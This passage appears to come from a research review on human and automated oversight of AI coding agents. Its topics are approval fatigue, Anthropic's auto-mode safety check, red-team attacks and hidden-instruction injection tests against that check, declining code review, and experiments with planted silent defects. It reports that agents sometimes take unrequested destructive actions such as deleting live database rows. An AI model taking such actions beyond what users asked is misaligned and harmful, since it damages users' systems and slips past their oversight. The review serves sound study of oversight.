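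*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people more often can therefore make an agent less safe. A reviewer who gets five requests may read them all, but one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval will probably approve a malicious action too. The testers' results give a rough idea of how much asking less often could help. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, and one dangerous command is equally likely to appear at any of them. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they have an 8% chance of catching it. Cutting the session to 20 prompts, with the dangerous one still among them, raises the chance to 17%, so people would still miss about five dangerous commands out of six. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' poor result, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

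An experiment with people outside the software industry also suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily mean more care. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group was asked about only ten actions, because an AI model had already approved eight of the harmless ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group first set rules for types of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so these results don't rule out fatigue in long sessions.

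Yan's first group did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because most of Yan's excessive actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. But Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, had no other work to do, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and saw one bad command among many good ones. Much of the apparent carelessness at a prompt may come from the prompt and the situation.

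### How far the results apply to real work

Anthropic paid for the test, reported it, and sells the product that performed better. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have approved dangerous commands because nobody's work was at risk in a practice environment. Developers might be more careful with their own company's customer database. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 76.6% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater powers over the computer. But real work also has deadlines, and one developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

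Real developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. The artificial setting seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, at least for commands that are clearly dangerous. The gap is probably smaller where the danger depends on what the user meant. A developer who asked the agent to delete old reset keys knows whether that included last week's, while the check has to infer it from the conversation. Anthropic found that in most of the early misses, the check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A tester on an invented project knows much less about what was intended than a developer on a real one, so the test gave people little chance to use their main advantage over the check.

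Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using an AI model to grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. This selection could create a difference between equally safe modes. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged those six among 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. The selection could also hide part of the check's advantage. The two groups may also differ because users choose their mode. Sessions with manual approval can include standing permissions,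 so a person may never have seen the harmful command.

Outsiders took part in some of the other tests. Apollo Research built artificial attacks on the check, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The check's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to try to steer agents in auto mode with instructions hidden in the material they read, and all 720 attempts failed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's report of the same name, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, since "Confirmation fatigue is real". He also notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions.

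Judging by these tests, a typical user who clicks through prompts is probably safer with the check, and a user who had switched the prompts off almost certainly is. The tests don't show an improvement for someone who reads and understands each command, because none of them measured such people separately. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

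### Developers who check the code but not the actions

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily approve actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked the same 203 developers about both in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. With about a hundred developers in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

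Reviewing an agent's code does not replace reviewing its actions, because some actions leave no trace in the code. If an agent copies the customer table to an outside service to test the reset page, the pull request may show no sign of it. Even so, 36% of the developers often approved access to the internet or outside services without close review, and 21% did so for passwords and other sensitive files. But developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to personal data without close review.

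Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. This is evidence against the more hopeful reading of Anthropic's February study, that experienced users replace approval with better monitoring, although 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

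All of these findings are self-reported, and the survey didn't ask about standing permissions. Approving a familiar action without a close look can also be quite reasonable. But people may overrate their own care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, which is much higher than the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, though the groups and situations differ. Another 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

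Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. A developer who approves the fiftieth command because the first 49 were fine has some reason to, given the agent's record, but one who is just tired would have approved a worse agent's command too. Software that learns from past approvals would ask for approval less often in both cases.

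Once a check handles most approvals, people can still find out afterwards what the agent did if somebody keeps a record and reads it. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Developers therefore mostly check the code itself, and there may be more of it to read. Anthropic reports that users at Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, although the most productive developers may also have been the first to adopt it.

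## Reviewing more code than people can read: a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure this by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's own records to track its work from January 2024 to April 2026. The company has several hundred engineers and sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

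The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, and many of its projects were recent, so their code was better suited to AI than older code. He et al. therefore treat the company's gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. The target also created a risk for review, since a pull request counted the same whether someone had studied it for an hour or nobody had opened it.

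### How much of the increase came from AI

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The main analysis used 564 of the developers, because someone active for only a month or two can't show much change over time. According to the tools' logs, 451 of those 564 started using AI and 113 never did.

Comparing these two groups directly would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than the other developers. He and his colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everybody, such as pressure from the target. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, an increase of 50%. If the output of developers whose AI use didn't change rose by 10% in the same months, they would attribute an increase of about 36% to AI (1.5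 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36).

The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's contribution is 1.46 times. About 12% came as a jump when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with use. The growth with use is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better AI models may have caused some of it, but by then too few people worked without AI for a good comparison. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

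Even the lower figure depends on the method. Estimates that summarised the effect of adopting AI as a single step ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the two lowest could have been due to chance. The evidence that AI raised output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on only about one more day a month, so most of the increase did not come from working longer. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Reviewers therefore had more real code to read, though these figures don't show how useful the extra code was.

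### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. This was more than the 2.09-fold rise in output per developer because the number of people writing code also grew, to about 1.5 times its earlier level (3.1 divided by 2.09). The number of reviewers grew by about the same factor, which would have kept the number of pull requests per reviewer steady if each author's output had not changed. Instead, each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, regardless of how much of the increase AI caused.

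The share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% before the target to 68% by April 2026. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

People were reviewing more code than before, even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages to these totals gives the following figures.

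| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, to 99. An AI system probably reviewed most of those. The published shares don't show how many had neither a human nor an AI review, but it was at most about 50, because an AI system reviewed 84% of all pull requests.

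A simple formula connects these figures. If *V* is the growth in pull requests, *R* the growth in reviewers, and *k* the growth in how many pull requests each reviewer covers, then

new share = old share × *R* × *k* / *V*.

If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests (*k* = 1), the share with a comment would have fallen from 39% to 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or about 19%. The actual figure was 21%, close to what we would expect if people had a fixed capacity for this kind of review and the company produced more code than they could cover. To keep the share at 39%, each reviewer would have had to comment on about twice as many pull requests, or the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

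The share of approvals without comment, by contrast, stayed at around half, so each reviewer gave nearly twice as many. He and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted reviews by person. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled.

### What a silent approval means

A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The reviewer may have studied every line and found nothing wrong, or talked to the author in person. Half of all pull requests were already approved silently before the target. And a written comment may only point out a spelling mistake.

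The change over time is harder to explain away. Reviewers who read twice as many changes, each as closely as before, should find about twice as many things to comment on, unless the changes became cleaner or AI reviewers raised the problems first. It seems unlikely that the changes became cleaner, because pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI reviewers might have raised the problems first, since they came into large-scale use at about the same time. If so, the company may have lost less than the table suggests.

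That comparison also shows that reviewers weren't approving AI's work without scrutiny. They were about as likely to review a pull request with the AI label as one without it, and the labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Review declined across the company's code as a whole, and by April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the label.

Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed careful human review.

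Some of this bypass was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A company that chooses this openly has delegated a task and can limit which changes qualify. The growth in silent approvals better fits the idea of losing control without deciding to. It required no rule change, and every approval still carried a person's name. It could continue for months while the number of merged pull requests, which managers had chosen to watch, kept improving.

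### Reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common

If weaker review had let many more faults through, developers should have had to undo or repair a larger share of their changes. He et al. first looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, and found that their share of all pull requests fell slightly. This is evidence that the company still had some effective control, because people were noticing bad changes and undoing them. But there were three times as many pull requests, so the total number of reverts still rose substantially, and more customers probably encountered a fault before someone removed it.

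They then checked whether authors had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging a pull request with the AI label, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging one without it. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, and the difference between these two increases was small enough to be chance, both after one week and after two. This suggests that the authors were busier in general and had no special need to make repairs.

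By April 2026, however, AI use had raised bug fixes per developer by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, or old faults that nobody previously had time for. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs. They also classified pull requests partly by title, and AI tools write clearer titles than people do, which may have made fixes easier to recognise.

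These measures work best for faults that cause trouble quickly. If a new version of the password-reset page stops sending emails, customers complain and someone reverts it the same day. But if the page works and its links never expire, nobody has a reason to revert it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 change in 100 used to contain a hidden fault like this, and that weaker review raised this to 2 in 100. There are now 310 pull requests for every 100 before, so the number of hidden faults would have risen from one to about six, while the revert rate would not have changed.

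The follow-up test counts a repair only if the same author makes it in the same project within two weeks. It doesn't count a colleague's fix to the reset page a month later, or a repair that a developer makes as part of a new feature. The company also decided which pull requests got the AI label, through a process the researchers couldn't observe, and may have given AI the safer changes. The researchers had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

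For these reasons, He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A slower decline would be hard to see, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the records end in April 2026. By then, much of the code that people checked least had been in use for only a few months.

The result is still evidence against the simple claim that less human review quickly leads to disaster. The company may even have been right to read less code, if AI reviewers found most of the faults that people used to find. But a steady revert rate is weak evidence that it was right, because it can't reveal the faults that careful reading is most needed to catch.

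### Slower review in other companies

A single company with unlimited AI tools and a public target could easily be unusual. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the economists Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms using 300 million records of coding, task tracking and calendar events. They compared firms that adopted AI at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers. Both code-completion tools and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain turned into more finished software. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often.

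This supports the claim that agents strain review, but it also shows that firms can respond differently. When reviews get longer and lead to more revisions, people are still pushing back on the code, and the firm gains less speed as a result. More revisions may also mean that agents' code has more problems. He and colleagues saw some of the same slowdown, but at their company a growing share of the code avoided it. An average over 718 firms could hide other companies where the same thing happened.

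Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, similarly found that AI brought large gains on individual coding tasks, but that these gains only partly turned into software that developers released and people used. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the production chain, and estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort. If so, a company gets little from more AI-written code unless people also do more work. It can hire or free up reviewers, accept the slower pace, or require less review. A target for merged pull requests makes the last option attractive, because less review raises the monthly count and any harm may not appear for a long time.

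Data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, suggest that other companies are also merging more code without review. *Agentic Code Review*, by the newsletter writer addyo, reports the firm's March 2026 figures for 22,000 developers. Merges without any review rose by 31% as teams moved from low to high AI use. At the company with the doubling target, the share of merges without human review almost tripled, from 11% to 32%. That company may be an extreme case, but the two sources may define review differently.

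Faros also found that incidents per pull request more than tripled. This can be consistent with the steady revert rate, since a team may repair a failure without reverting the change that caused it. But addyo points out that Faros earns money from companies that worry about such problems. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect incidents. The figures are a reason to measure incidents directly, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused them.

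General statements from companies don't show how closely people read the code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Engineers could be reading all of that code closely, approving most of it without comment, or doing something in between.

### Reviewers who push back

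Review doesn't always weaken as the use of agents grows. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' code became more common in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, but by early 2026 this share had fallen to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. They warn that such results depend on what counts as review. In 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code looks better reviewed than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but worse if they count as the author.

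Reviewers say they are selective. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, all with code review experience and varying exposure to AI-written pull requests. Respondents mostly considered whether a change was ready for review, and didn't reject one just because AI had written it. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond the usual automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the pull request, pass it to someone else, examine it with suspicion or reject it.

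Rahman and colleagues call the missing work "reviewability debt", and even a correct change can have a lot of it. Suppose an agent's new version of the reset page works, but its description doesn't explain why links now last a day instead of an hour. The reviewer has to find out whether someone asked for this, whether the agent misunderstood, and whether it matters. The developer who gave the instruction could have answered in a sentence. This helps explain why review can take longer even when the code is no worse.

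The survey records what people say they do, partly in response to invented scenarios, and people under pressure may act differently. Volunteers who maintain a public project can also turn away a stranger's work more easily than an employee can refuse a colleague's when both have a target to meet. The respondents' answers are therefore compatible with the silent approvals at the company. They suggest that reviewers know what they need to judge a change, and that an organisation can make it easier or harder for them to insist on it.

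Giving reviewers AI tools hasn't clearly solved the problem of volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI to help with reviews, but the results didn't support the idea that it removes the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that people often turn to AI because they already have too much to review, so its users might have been worse off without it. Asking authors to explain and test their changes before submitting them would address the problem earlier, but it would take up some of the time the agent had saved. At a company that counts merged pull requests, that time appears only as lower output, unless the company also measures how much of its code people have examined.

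## Missing faults that give no sign: experiments and interviews with programmers

The company that doubled its output could count the changes its developers undid, but not the faults nobody noticed. A silent defect is a fault in code that passes the available checks and gives no visible sign, such as a password-reset link that works but never expires. Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks as well as the code, since a test that tried the link again after an hour would expose this one. Researchers have to plant silent defects in code to find out how many of them people miss.

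In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this with 36 people. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight students and four working professionals, about how they check its work. The interviewees checked closely when a task mattered, and less closely when it didn't or when they were in a hurry. They also checked less when the AI had a good record. Once it was doing a good job, one of them thought, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Much of this was deliberate, and it fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth doing.

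Some lapses were unintentional. One person said that when they were really busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking. Another noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People could also keep sending prompts and approving commands without evaluating anything, caring only whether the result worked. Interviews can't show how common such lapses are, because people can report only the ones they later noticed.

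### The experiment with planted faults

Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' bills or merging overlapping class times. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, the code had a silent defect but passed the checks supplied with the task. In the last two, the code failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

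Participants readily identified the visible failures, partly because they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one attempt with no usable result. With so few attempts, chance alone could have moved that figure by about ten percentage points either way. The figure depended even more on which faults were chosen. Nine of 12 people fixed the defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 fixed the one in the class-times task.

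In the billing task, the function had to calculate what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations, when it should have subtracted them. The table uses invented amounts to show what three possible tests would reveal.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
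| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is sensible, because cancellations are part of the task, but it can't expose this defect. To find it, someone has to either think of trying a refund and know that the answer should be zero, or read the code. In the class-times task, the defect was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that started at ten.

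### Feeling careful, looking careful and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as reading code, running tests or asking questions. Effective oversight is finding the planted defect and fixing it. A person can have the first two without the third, much as they can have nominal control without effective control.

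Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their success. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. A team would therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after each task, so finding a fault may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

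The clearest difference was in time on the task, which averaged 10.8 minutes for defects that participants resolved and 5.8 minutes for those they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more faults. Participants also spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded and 43% when they failed. They may have been reading or thinking, which a company that measured attention by keystrokes would count as idleness.

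Eye movements didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Successful attempts had fewer pauses of the eye per minute across all participants, but more among the 16 people who had one success and one failure. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from failures either. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review human-written code, with some parts falsely labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, but their eyes moved in jumps as large as those in the unlabelled parts, which suggests that they read the labelled parts no more thoroughly.

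### Where the checking broke down

Few people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment simply accepted the code; in 65 of the 71 attempts, they did more than run the required checks. The table shows where each attempt ended.

| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
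| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants most often failed by making a generic check, one not aimed at any particular fault, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 26 of the 35 cases where people produced evidence of the defect, they went on to fix it. The hardest step was thinking of what might be wrong. One participant succeeded by noticing that the supplied example didn't test the requirement that the code ignore capital letters, and then testing it.

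Generic checks are also common outside experiments. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of people who write code for science, 52.8% described running AI-written code to see whether it worked without errors, and 19.4% described reading it. Running the billing function this way would have produced a total and no error message.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so these figures could easily change in a larger study. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who often delegates to agents may get quicker at giving instructions without getting better at imagining how the code could fail.

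People also improved within the session, fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had really performed. They targeted their extra checks better and interpreted the results better, but didn't make these checks more often. This is good evidence that people can learn to find such faults, but it is less encouraging for ordinary work, where nobody tells developers which silent defects they missed. Some of the gain may also have come from practice or from suspicion, since one participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions".

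Seeing a visible failure first made little difference, on average, to whether participants fixed a silent defect. They fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, and a similar share of those that came after it. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that renewed attention may fade quickly, but caution that those 11 cases came from only six people.

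People may do better or worse at work than they did in the experiment. Participants were 25 years old on average, mostly intermediate programmers, and had no stake in the code. One said they would have checked more if the tasks had felt serious. Professionals also know their own systems, and might remember that customers often ask for refunds. But every task in the experiment was a single short function with its requirements written out, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. A reviewer at work may face hundreds of lines with no full list of requirements, and has less reason to expect a fault in any one change. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of silent defects a professional team would catch. The experiment is better evidence that people can be active and confident and still miss a fault.

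### Four shortcuts and when they fail

Professional developers have less time per line of code than the participants had, so they take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and identified four ways they reduce the work of reviewing an agent's code. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could examine in full, rather than laziness.

**Trusting the plan.** The developers had helped to write the plans and mostly gave agents tasks that took a minute or less, so the code had few chances to differ from the plan. Trusting the plan doesn't work when the code differs from it in a detail, for example by failing to subtract refunds.

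**Passing tests don't prove that code is correct.** A computer can rerun tests after every change, and a failed test shows where to look. But a test covers only what its author thought of, so developers who rely on tests instead of reading the code must be able to tell good tests from bad ones.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar ability in 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions as correct but only 49% of wrong ones as wrong, about as often as a coin toss would. They were equally confident in both cases. Experience didn't predict accuracy, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' smaller experiment. The assertions came from older AI models. Newer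 models may well write better ones, but that wouldn't make people better at spotting the wrong ones that remain.

Developers often skim the agent's summary, the names of new functions or a diagram of how data moves through the code. Skimming can quickly reveal a missing file or an unneeded function, but it is poorly suited to finding a fault like the one in the class-times task, where a single symbol was wrong. Summaries can also mislead. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers judged an assertion less accurately when its comment left out part of what the assertion required than when the comment was exact. They also felt more confident with the incomplete comment than with no comment.

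A developer who has never used a code library may have to trust the agent's way of using it. The agent may well know the library better, but this is when the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One interviewee gave two different agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes. If each independently misses one fault in five, both miss one in 25. But if an ambiguous request misleads both in the same way, their agreement gives no extra assurance.

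Asking an agent to review the work may not add much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects, and found that agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. Agents' code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, so the agents were weaker at noticing mistakes than at writing code.

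Each shortcut is more dangerous when it replaces independent evidence with evidence from the same source as the others. If the agent misunderstands refunds before it starts, its plan, code, tests and summary may all contain the same mistake, and a developer who reads all four will find that they agree. The developer would learn more by trying one refund by hand than by reading any of them.

### Why one correction can mean reading everything again

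Some of the interviewed developers reviewed the whole change again after each correction. They could have saved time by reading only the new lines, which comparison tools can show, but that is enough only if the parts of the program are independent, and the behaviour of one line often depends on another.

Suppose a developer has checked the password-reset page and asks the agent to make reset links last a day instead of an hour. The agent changes a shared time setting that also controls how long customers stay logged in. Customers who used a public computer now stay logged in for a day, even though the log-in code hasn't changed. One of the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted was similar. The code correctly merged labels that differed only in capitalization, then separated them again when it sorted the list. Someone who had approved the merging step would have had to read the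 sorting step to learn that it undid the merge.

If a full reading takes 30 minutes and the agent then makes three corrections, rereading everything after each one brings the total to two hours. Reading only the new lines, at three minutes per correction, brings it to 39 minutes. Few developers with a deadline will reread everything every time, and they may usually be right not to.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 software features that the agents built in stages without human checks. When an agent's new behaviour worked, it had broken earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of cases. Old errors were a greater problem. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error and kept building on the faulty code. This gives a developer short of time reason to put the most care into the first reading and to rerun the old tests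 after each correction. The 3.3% covers only behaviour that the researchers' tests could detect, so some damage may have gone unnoticed.

### Professionals who keep control

Other researchers have seen experienced developers supervise agents closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. "Vibing" means letting an AI write software without paying much attention to the code. Nine of the 13, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output with suspicion. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra software. The last developer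 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing system.

These developers also gave the agent work in small pieces. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time. Four made corrections by hand, partly to avoid explaining everything to the agent again. Correcting by hand also limits the rereading problem, since people know which lines they changed. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time on average.

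This is evidence that professionals can delegate the writing of code and still direct the work. It conflicts less with the experiment than the paper's title suggests, because Huang and colleagues observed how developers oversaw the agents but did not measure how many faults the developers missed. One developer said of a large change made with agents, "I don't think we've caught a single bug". That could mean the code had no bugs or that its bugs were silent. In the experiment, even the advanced programmers left about 43% of the silent defects unfixed.

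Dhanorkar and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile, because the professionals they interviewed in the same summer talked much more about skimming and trust. Some of the difference probably comes from the methods. A developer thinking aloud in front of two researchers may read more carefully than usual, while one describing a typical week may admit to shortcuts. Both teams also found a similar range of behaviour. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed approved every line, and in both studies people relied more on the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. The samples, of 13 and 17 people, are too small to show how common careful reading is among professionals. Huang and colleagues' survey was larger, but they recruited from AI-related projects on GitHub and only 6% of those they contacted responded.

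In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 99.1% said they had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. One such bug in years of work was enough to count, and the figure includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer of these bugs. This doesn't prove that careful reading was the cause, but it suggests that the habits Huang and colleagues observed are worth keeping.

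It is harder to tell from a single session whether developers keep them. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a study that questioned developers twice, one developer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. Another was spending more time than before on whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. Overall, the work of developers who answered both times shifted towards verification. Huang and colleagues expect better agents to reduce the need to read every line, but not the need for supervision.

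## Losing the understanding that checking needs

In the experiment with planted faults, the hardest step was thinking of what might be wrong with a change. Developers at work have to know their own system to do this.

Suppose the password-reset page always waits half a second before it answers. A developer asks an agent to make the page faster, the agent removes the wait, and the tests pass. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know what the code is for, which includes hiding who is a customer. The reviewer also has to know how the code's parts depend on each other. The server sends an email only to registered addresses, so without the wait it answers sooner for unknown ones, and a stranger can identify customers by timing the responses. It also helps to know the reasons for earlier choices, in this case that a former colleague added the wait to hide that difference. A patient reader could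 work out the dependency from the code, but not the reason for the wait.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) adds two other kinds. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of how its system works and how to change it safely. Intent debt is missing or outdated documentation of the goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents need to understand what the system is for.

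The reset page could have any one of these debts without the others. If five files each contain their own copy of the time limit, the page has technical debt. If nobody on the team can predict what happens when the wait disappears, the team has cognitive debt, even if the code is tidy. If no document mentions that the page must hide who is a customer, the project has intent debt, even while the colleague who added the wait still works there and remembers why. Once that colleague leaves, the team has cognitive debt too, because newcomers can't learn the reason from anyone. Teams can repair technical debt later, but Storey warns that they may never recover a reason they didn't record at the time.

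One student team in a course Storey taught got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking unexpected parts of their product. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. Experienced developers can lose track too. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes an evening of AI-assisted work that produced more than 20 saved changes, none of which Storey recorded in the project's map of design decisions. An AI check the next day found that the new code contradicted a decision still listed as accepted, so a colleague who joined that day would have learned the opposite of what the code did.

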